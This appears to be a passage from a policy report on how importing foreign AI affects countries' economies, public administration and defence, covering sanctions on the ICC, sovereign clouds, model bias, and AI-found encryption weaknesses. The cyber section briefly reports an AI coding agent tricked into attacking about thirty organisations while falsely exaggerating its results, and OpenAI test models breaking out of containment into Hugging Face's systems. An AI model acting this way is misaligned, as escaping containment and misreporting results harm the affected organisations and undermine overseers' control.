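A country can also lose from AI without importing any, because AI may reduce what foreigners will pay for its exports. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, analyse a poor country that has labour but no capital. It exports simple goods, such as textiles, to rich countries, which combine them with capital to make consumer goods. World output is

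Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. They treat automation as a rise in α. Firms adopt the new technology if capital is plentiful enough for it to raise output, but labour's smaller share of that output may still be worth less than before. For a small rise in α, wages fall if

K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

Suppose K/L is 3 in the model's units and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12 per cent, but labour's income falls by 7 per cent. All of the poor country's income comes from labour, so it also falls by 7 per cent. If K/L is 8, output rises by 23 per cent and labour's income rises by 3 per cent. The model's units are arbitrary, so we cannot tell directly from real statistics on capital and labour which case applies.

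A government could tax people in its country who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no such arrangement exists between countries. They also expect AI to lead to monopolies, because it is expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. A few "superstar countries" might then collect most of the profits.

Their results are less gloomy over longer periods, because higher returns encourage people to accumulate capital, which raises wages again. In their standard model with only capital and labour, workers always end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, workers may lose permanently while the owners of those resources gain.

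Call centres and software offices, not textile factories, are the workplaces most exposed to today's AI. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, roughly 8 per cent of the country's GDP. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI could close off this route to middle-class jobs in many developing countries. So far AI has also helped these workers. In a study cited by the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 per cent more productive with AI assistance. With that gain, the same number of calls would need 13 per cent fewer workers, so jobs would be lost unless lower prices brought in more business.

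### The White House's "Great Divergence"

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It presents clear evidence that the United States leads in producing AI, but its figures show that use is much less concentrated there. The United States accounted for 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of global generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent.

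The council also collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, mostly over about ten years and for the United States or the world. These estimates range from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. The council argues that AI investment, which added to American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in early 2025, seems to rule out the lowest ones. This is unconvincing, because those estimates mainly concern how much more an economy can produce once it uses AI, and half a year of spending on data centres and equipment cannot settle that.

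Its comparison of growth rates is weaker still. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 per cent for the G7. But the partnership formed only in December 2025, so membership cannot explain the growth.

The council has an interest in the answer, because its report was written to promote sales of American AI and it has little reason to dwell on what those sales cost the buyers. The council advises a president who has declared that America will win the AI race, and it describes his policy as seeking "global dominance through technology exports". It lists among the policy's successes a European commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, which equals about 0.2 per cent of the European Union's annual GDP.

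In one of the studies the council surveyed, Cristian Alonso and colleagues find the largest American gains, and a divergence between countries, if AI mainly replaces unskilled labour. But rich countries have more of the jobs that AI would devalue if it mainly replaced skilled labour instead.

### Estimates by country

The most detailed international estimates come from *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). They model a world economy with several industries, in which countries differ in their exposure to AI, readiness to use it and access to it. They find that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better readiness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

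*Perspectives from Around the World 223*, a column from the Japanese research institute RIETI, gives ten-year figures that appear to come from the same model. If AI raises productivity strongly, output rises by 5.4 per cent in the United States, 3.0 to 3.5 per cent in emerging markets and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries.

These figures imply only a small divergence. The ratio of American to low-income output would rise by 2.6 per cent over ten years, which a low-income country could make up in three years by growing one percentage point faster than the United States. The uncertainty about AI's total effect is much larger. The IMF expects AI to add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Over ten years that adds up to between 1 and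 8 per cent. The RIETI scenario also assumes that no region faces restrictions on AI technology, so it leaves out the cut-offs and export limits that worry importing states most.

The World Bank used a simpler method in June 2026. It added a fixed amount to annual productivity growth from 2026 to 2039 and calculated the effect on output. In the lowest scenario, growth is 0.6 percentage points higher each year, which raises output by about 9 per cent by 2039. In the highest, growth is about 1.9 points higher and output rises by 30 per cent. The calculation can't show which countries would gain most, because the Bank assumed the same productivity gain for rich and poor countries, an assumption it calls "especially optimistic" for the poorer ones.

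According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 14.2 per cent of jobs at risk in high-income countries but only 4.5 per cent in developing ones. It could make another 18.7 per cent of jobs more productive in high-income countries and 16.2 per cent in developing ones. The foreword to the full report gives higher figures for automation, over a third and under a tenth of jobs respectively, so the estimates depend heavily on how a job at risk is defined.

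The next table applies the lower figures to the import-bill example, assuming that foreign AI takes over all the jobs at risk, that those jobs pay average wages, and that wages are 55 per cent of GDP in both countries.

| Share of GDP | High-income importer | Developing importer |
|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Paid abroad if AI costs 20% of the wage | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Paid abroad if AI costs 90% of the wage | 7.0% | 2.2% |
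| Saved at home if AI costs 20% of the wage | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Saved at home if AI costs 90% of the wage | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Rich importers such as Germany and Japan have the most to lose from an AI monopoly and the most to gain from competition. Poorer importers have less at stake in what they pay for AI. Their larger risks are losing exports of office work and missing the productivity gains that richer countries get. The United Nations Development Programme stresses the second risk in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), because countries start from such unequal positions.

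### How a delay could become a large gap

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, reaches a far more extreme result by assuming, as Davidson does, that AI eventually makes growth very fast. He works for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In his model, machines take over a growing share of all tasks, and each task switches from people to machines when machines become cheaper. That happens later in poor countries, where wages are lower and machines are more expensive to finance and run. The delay is

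delay = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines cost ten times as much relative to wages as in rich countries automates about ten years later. In the central case, rich countries automate fully within 15 years and eventually grow at 18 per cent a year. A ten-year delay then leaves average income in developing countries at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

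The delay depends mostly on how fast machines get cheaper. At the slowest rate cited by the White House's economists, AI prices halve about every four months, so the same tenfold disadvantage would delay the automation of office work by only about a year. Physical goods such as robots, drones and self-driving lorries get cheaper more slowly. Latham-Proença concedes in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* that his main point matters much less if machines do not automate physical work, because poorer countries could then specialise in it.

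### Why buyers may keep most of the gains

When AI makes cognitive work cheaper, the resources used alongside it become more valuable, and most of these are outside the states that produce AI. A German factory still needs its machines and electricians after using an American model to redesign its production line, and Brazilian farmland stays in Brazil when AI improves the harvest. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when capital replaces labour in this way, the owners of natural resources gain immediately, because output rises and nothing replaces the resources. Much of the gain may therefore stay in an importing state, though not necessarily with its workers.

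Displaced workers can also move to other jobs as long as AI cannot do everything. The World Bank expects spending and employment to shift towards work that is hard to automate, such as care and repairs. People mostly buy those services locally. Productivity grows slowly in such work, so the shift would create jobs but hold back overall growth.

Some useful AI costs so little that the import bill barely matters. The World Bank describes Rori, a tutoring system in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. It gave pupils nearly a full year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560. Small models can run offline on ordinary hardware, so no supplier can keep raising the price of using them. The Bank chose to highlight these successes, and the average pilot probably does worse.

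Most past inventors kept little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2 per cent of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got most of the rest. AI developers may keep more, because customers who rent a model cannot take it apart to copy it. So far, however, open-weight developers have matched each advance within months.

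The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that stronger competition in AI could lower the markups investors expect and cause financial markets to fall, even if AI raises productivity as hoped. Importing states would then pay less for AI, but the fall could hurt their banks and pension funds.

Some countries also earn money from the AI boom by selling parts for AI hardware. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* found that AI-driven demand was lifting the economies most involved in the technology supply chain. South Korea, for example, buys American models but sells the memory chips they run on, while most importing countries have nothing comparable to sell.

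### Figures that would show who gains

The two views predict different movements in a few statistics that governments and companies could publish.

| Figure | If suppliers keep most of the gain | If buyers keep most of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of AI as a share of the wage it replaces | Stays close to the wage | Falls towards the cost of running the model |
| Suppliers' profit margins | Stay high for years | Fall as competitors catch up |
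| AI service imports as a share of GDP | Rise faster than the work AI does | Rise more slowly than the work AI does |
| Household income after inflation | Rises little | Rises |

Import figures are ambiguous on their own. If the price of AI halves and a country uses three times as much, its import bill rises by half even though it is getting a better deal. Official statistics also tend to mix AI with other computer services, and an American firm that sells through an Irish subsidiary may appear in a customer's accounts as an Irish supplier.

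The labour share, the part of GDP that goes to wages, can fall further when importing AI leaves GDP higher. In the import-bill example, it starts at 55 per cent and, before the displaced workers find new jobs, falls to 50 per cent under competition but only to 52 per cent under monopoly. Wages fall equally in both cases, but employers' profits rise more under competition, so wages are a smaller share of a larger GDP. A falling labour share is therefore a sign that AI is replacing workers, but only the import bill and domestic profits show where the money went.

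Low margins can also give a false impression that competition will last. If suppliers are selling below cost to win customers, as the French AI and Digital Council believes they have done, they may raise prices once some competitors have failed. Low margins would be stronger evidence of lasting competition if they continued after suppliers stopped selling below cost.

AI companies' foreign revenue from AI would show the size of the transfer, but the available figures give only a rough idea of it. About four-fifths of ChatGPT's traffic came from outside the United States in late 2025, though many of those users pay nothing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft each earn about half of their revenue abroad, mostly from advertising, software and cloud services other than AI.

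Spending on imported AI is still small compared with whole economies. Even if foreigners paid for all of Anthropic's sales, about $65 billion a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of the GDP of the world outside the United States. Foreign spending on AI services would have to be more than ten times that amount to cost importing states 1.1 per cent of their GDP, as in the competitive example.

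## Foreign AI in public administration and law

Governments also buy foreign AI for their own work, where its influence over decisions matters more than its price. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and revise its laws. British civil servants have sorted public comments on proposed rules with a tool that relies on American models. In 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT whether an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment, and included its answers in his ruling.

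The law still gave each of these decisions to a person. But an official who receives 200 recommendations a day has little more than two minutes for each and will probably accept most of them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a foreign model could in practice decide benefit claims even though a ministry's staff sign them.

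A government can lose practical control in four ways. The service may stop, the supplier's government may obtain the data, the model may have values or omissions that the importing government would not choose, and officials may be unable to inspect or correct it.

### Loss of service at the International Criminal Court

The best-documented loss of service happened at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor at the time, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Anyone who gave Khan technological support risked fines and prison. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s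 work*).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. But a spokesperson confirmed a process "that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", during which Microsoft was in contact with the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports another version of the company's account, in which the court itself moved Khan's email. An American order therefore led to an official of a foreign institution, Khan, losing the service, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the decision.

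The International Criminal Court depended on American companies for much more than email. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes an online portal that uses machine learning to help prosecutors review information from witnesses and governments. It also describes a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the Chicago company Relativity for software to analyse evidence. When the court chose its systems in the 2010s, it did not consider the suppliers' nationality. There is no sign that the 2025 sanctions cut off these tools, but staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court.

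In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that eleven months later the court had stopped using Microsoft's software. But choosing local suppliers did not remove the risk of losing services because of American sanctions. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that the Dutch cloud and email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court for fear of such sanctions.

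On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court and gave American companies six months to end their business with it (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026). The same day, the Treasury issued a licence for certain telecommunications and enterprise software (notice in Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The licence has no end date, according to a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). The court can therefore still buy such software from American companies, but only while the US government allows it.

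The ICC is an easier target than most governments because it has no market or army. Sanctions on a French or Japanese ministry would cost American companies far more. But suppliers may also withdraw a service voluntarily. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed reports that Microsoft had ended some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after an investigation found the unit was using them for mass surveillance.

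### Access to data

The US CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand them over and won in a federal appeals court in 2016. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the act, which requires American providers to comply with such warrants even when the data is stored abroad.

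In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He answered under oath that he could not, but said this had never happened. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada threatened its sovereignty over that data.

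The CLOUD Act mainly concerns criminal investigations, in which American officials need a warrant or another legal order. Intelligence agencies can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without an individual warrant. The targets would not normally find out, so the lack of a public case involving a foreign ministry's AI requests is only weak evidence that no such requests have been collected.

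AI requests can reveal more than finished documents do. A ministry that asks a model to compare three negotiating positions discloses its options before it has chosen one. Encryption protects stored files if the ministry alone holds the key, but a model has to work on readable text. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by keeping the text encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The ministry must then trust the processor's maker, which is usually American.

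### Values and omissions

A model's answers depend on the texts its developer chose for training, the answers that human raters preferred and the rules the developer added. The Chinese and American governments influence those rules through policies on which foreign customers have no vote. China's 2023 regulations require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a July 2025 order by President Trump limits American agencies to buying models that meet his administration's standard of political neutrality.

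Censorship is easiest to measure when a model refuses to answer. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. Omissions and false statements are harder for a user to notice. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI has an interest in finding this, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

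American models also have a slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These tests cover older models and the politics of the producer states, so an importing government can learn little from them about how a current model would treat, say, a dispute over customary land in Indonesia.

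Political training may also affect a model's non-political work. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 27 per cent when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training.

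Even a slight bias in a model can affect many people if a whole agency uses it. Suppose an agency decides a million benefit claims a year and a tenth of them are borderline. If its model refuses three percentage points more of the borderline claims than the law requires, 3,000 people a year are wrongly denied benefits. Human caseworkers are biased too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model makes the same mistake in every office.

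### Inspection and correction

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a public body cannot, or will not, check a supplier's system. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, came from the Japanese-owned company Fujitsu and sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts relied on Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran local post offices. English courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it, and the defendants could not examine the system. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could have caused the shortfalls.

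The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions and defended Horizon long after staff had raised doubts, so foreign ownership was not the only fault. Horizon was ordinary software, and experts could eventually trace its errors to particular defects. In a language model, no line of code explains why it recommended refusing a claim. The model can write a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the recommendation.

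A model can also change after a government has tested it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that updates and further training can gradually shift its behaviour away from what the buyer intended. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reports that GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time in March 2023, but 51 per cent of the time on the same questions in June. Suppliers now commonly offer fixed versions but eventually retire them, and the customer then has to test the replacement.

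Users can correct a model more extensively when its weights are open. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry with skilled engineers could do something similar, though it would first have to know what the model left out.

### Local data centres run by foreign suppliers

The remedy suppliers most often pitch to governments is a "sovereign" cloud, which keeps their data and computing inside the country. The research firm Gartner forecasts that spending on such clouds will rise by 35.6 per cent in 2026, according to CIO Dive. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July study for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sorts these clouds into three types. The last two columns of the table apply those types to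 the first two problems of control.

| Type of cloud | Example | If Washington orders a cut-off | American access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs it, with extra controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | The supplier can stop the service | The supplier must obey American orders, but cannot read stored files if only the customer has the key |
| A local company runs it on the supplier's technology | S3NS and Bleu in France | It keeps running, but may lose updates | Much harder to compel |
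| Local staff run it, disconnected from the supplier's network | Google Distributed Cloud | It keeps running and gradually falls behind | Little or none in normal use |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. Staff living in the EU run it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives less legal protection than a cloud owned by a local partner. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to challenge any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the extra controls do not remove the companies from American jurisdiction.

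The study concludes that the large American suppliers' offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. It adds that smaller companies' claims to sovereignty are more about location and jurisdiction than about where the components come from. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, relies on Nvidia's chips.

Running a closed foreign model in a local data centre does not change the model's values or let the government inspect it. OpenAI lets partner countries adapt its models to local languages and keep data within their borders, but not inspect or modify the underlying systems. Partner countries also depend on the company's business plans, which can change, as when OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project.

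Keeping data in one country can make a service less reliable. HFS Research, a consultancy, says that after a strike on Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain in March 2026, customers whose data-residency rules tied them to that region could not switch to another. In February 2022, days before the Russian invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that it could move government data to clouds abroad.

Meinhardt and colleagues relied mainly on company announcements and did not test whether any cloud would keep working after a cut-off. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's four authors advises Google. These ties make the study's criticism of the companies more credible, but they are a reason for caution about its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers.

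### Contracts, audits and replaceable suppliers

Governments have used foreign databases and office software for decades without losing control of policy, and some people think they can manage foreign AI the same way. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the London think tank IPPR, describes one camp that thinks Britain should accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can.

Contracts can cover some of the risk. In November 2025 the German software company SAP and Microsoft agreed that SAP would keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in an emergency, including under sanctions (Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025)). But HFS Research points out that standard clauses do not cover cases where a government targets a named customer. No contract can release a supplier from its own country's law, as Anthropic's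 customers learned in June 2026.

Audits are more promising, because a model is in some ways easier to test than a caseworker. An auditor comparing two groups' refusal rates on borderline claims would need about 4,400 past cases from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points. With a model, the auditor can submit the same file twice and change only the applicant's surname or region. This usually takes far fewer cases, but it detects only the kinds of bias that the auditor thinks to test for.

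AI models are also easier to replace than most government software. Requests and answers are mostly plain text, so an agency that has prepared can send its requests to a different model within days, though it must repeat its tests. Replacing office software takes much longer. *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Dutch government is testing a replacement for Microsoft's products but does not expect a first release until the end of 2027. Switching from one American model to another protects an agency against a supplier's failure or a price rise, but not against an order that covers all American suppliers.

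### Delegated judgement and lost skills

Dependence on AI differs from dependence on older software when the AI takes over judgement. A database stores a benefit claim and a word processor prints the decision, but a caseworker still assesses the evidence. If a model assesses the evidence instead and the service stops, the agency loses part of its ability to decide claims, even if it has a copy of every file.

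Staff who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths that can become bowel cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall, and nobody knows whether judges or benefit officers would lose skill as quickly.

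Staff cuts would make the loss harder to reverse. If an agency with 600 caseworkers loses 15 per cent of them each year and hires no replacements, it will have 266 after five years. In the first year it could have managed a cut-off by returning to the old procedure, but after five years it would have less than half the staff it needs to do so. Its vulnerability would have grown even if its contract, supplier and model had stayed the same.

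An agency could slow this loss by having staff decide a random tenth of cases without the model, which would also show whether the model's decisions had begun to differ from theirs. The agency would lose about a tenth of the savings in staff time, and a finance ministry might well cut the practice after a few years without an interruption in service.

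## Foreign AI in defence and cyber security

Losing access to AI slows a benefits agency's casework, but it could leave the engineers who protect a power grid facing attackers who still have theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is therefore becoming part of national cyber defence. The evidence on AI in cyber security is better than for most military uses of AI, because testers can measure how far a model gets in an attack on a simulated network.

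### The argument from cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski reason in four steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of an attack, because skilled labour has been the main limit on how many organisations a group can attack.
2. Attackers can get nearly the best AI whatever governments decide. They can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts with closed ones.
3. Defenders need comparable tools to find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them.
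4. Most countries get the best tools from abroad, and the supplier's government can revoke access within days.

An importing state could then lose the best AI for defence while facing attackers who have something almost as good.

Some evidence already suggests that AI can reduce the human work needed for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, although only a few intrusions succeeded. Some of the results it reported were exaggerated or false, so the operators had to check them by hand. Nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

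Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported more systematic evidence in March 2026. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, nearly six times as many steps as the best public models had managed eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A human expert takes about 20 hours to complete a comparable simulation, which would cost £2,000 at £100 an hour. A group could make about 30 attempts with AI for the same money, though most would stall partway.

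The NCSC cautioned that no public model completed the attack, that the models did much worse at stages for which they had little training data, and that their activity was fairly easy to detect. Newer models soon got further. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack, and the open-weight Kimi K3 later did so once.

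Woodward and Rogoyski say that basic security failings, such as software nobody has updated, still account for most successful intrusions, so they regard losing frontier AI as more a future danger than a present one. Official advice is consistent with this. The British government recommends the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. New Zealand's NCSC also calls ordinary security controls the best defence in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. For now, a hospital that runs ten-year-old software would gain more from replacing it than from access to Mythos.

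AI helps defenders who have already done the basics. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and SQLite's developers fixed it in time. The British government uses frontier models to find weaknesses that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to detect, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026). IBM found that organisations that used AI extensively in security saved over $2 million per breach on average, but they are probably better run in other ways too.

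The argument is weakest where it assumes that attackers will have AI that defenders lack, because any near-frontier model that a criminal can download is also available to a ministry in Nairobi. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in cyber operations until 2027, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. A cut-off would therefore hurt an importing state most if its opponent were a foreign intelligence service with better models of its own.

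In a cut-off, defenders would also lose the months they get to prepare when they have a strong model before attackers do, even if an equally good open model appears later.

Importing states are also exposed to accidents in producer states. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to be confined to a test environment broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain models, which any country can improve on its own networks without building a frontier model.

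### Who received Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, mainly large American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it.

Winter-Levy describes how access was extended to fifteen partner countries so that foreign institutions could examine their own systems too. The American order of June 2026 ended their access. More than 170 countries were outside the arrangement from the start.

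No intrusion is publicly known to have happened because a foreign defender lost access to Mythos, though organisations often take months to discover a breach.

Companies also restrict access on their own initiative. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that the company would at first limit the strongest features to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

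### Secret weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Someone who finds a shortcut may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two new attacks found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use.

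The companies handled later findings differently. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to *post-quantum* encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to remove several common methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

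Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

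Two American companies and the US government therefore know which systems are weak and how weak they are, while most other governments have only a general warning. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call to change encryption. How much the US government told them is not public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat.

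A rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what the missing knowledge is worth. A secret is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years its owner needs to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until an opponent can break the old kind. A foreign ministry whose cables must stay secret for ten years, and which needs five years to change its systems, is exposed if anyone can break them within 15 years. The ministry can estimate x and y for itself. The US government can now estimate z much better than the ministry can.

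The NSA protects American networks and also intercepts foreign communications, so an undisclosed weakness could help it do both. There is no evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses. Any country can follow the public advice to change encryption and protect its future messages without knowing what the flaw is, but this does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later, and American agencies could do the same.

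The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, which the agency disputes, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for her work on cryptography, responded with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

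Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but past cases partly support her. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out public-key encryption by 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics reinvented it within about four years. IBM and the NSA kept their secret longer. They knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974, and academics published it only around 1990. The new secret will probably not last nearly as long, since two companies have already found such weaknesses separately and other laboratories are only months behind them.

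### What an importing military inherits

An army that buys foreign AI also gets decisions that other people made for their own purposes.

| What it inherits | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Design choices | A model trained on one army's vehicles and terrain may misidentify another's |
| Terms of use | The model may refuse a task that the importing state considers lawful |
| Updates | A system may behave differently from the version the army tested, or stop improving |
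| The supplier's veto | The supplier or its government may withhold the service in a particular place or war |

*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) compares dependence on foreign AI in defence with India's purchase of Rafale fighter jets. France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorization to fit its own weapons to the jets.

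Gupta also warns that a supplier could slow a service or make it less accurate without admitting it. She gives no example. A buyer could detect many such changes by running the same tests every day, but probably not in the first hours of a war.

In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and reports, and helps officers choose targets. The system is subject to American law, which matters little to NATO's European members while they and the United States are fighting on the same side. But Denmark could not count on Maven in a dispute with the United States over Greenland.

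India is a less certain case. Gupta says that 90 per cent of its AI compute runs on American servers and that India used AI-assisted targeting in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, but she does not show that the targeting depended on those servers.

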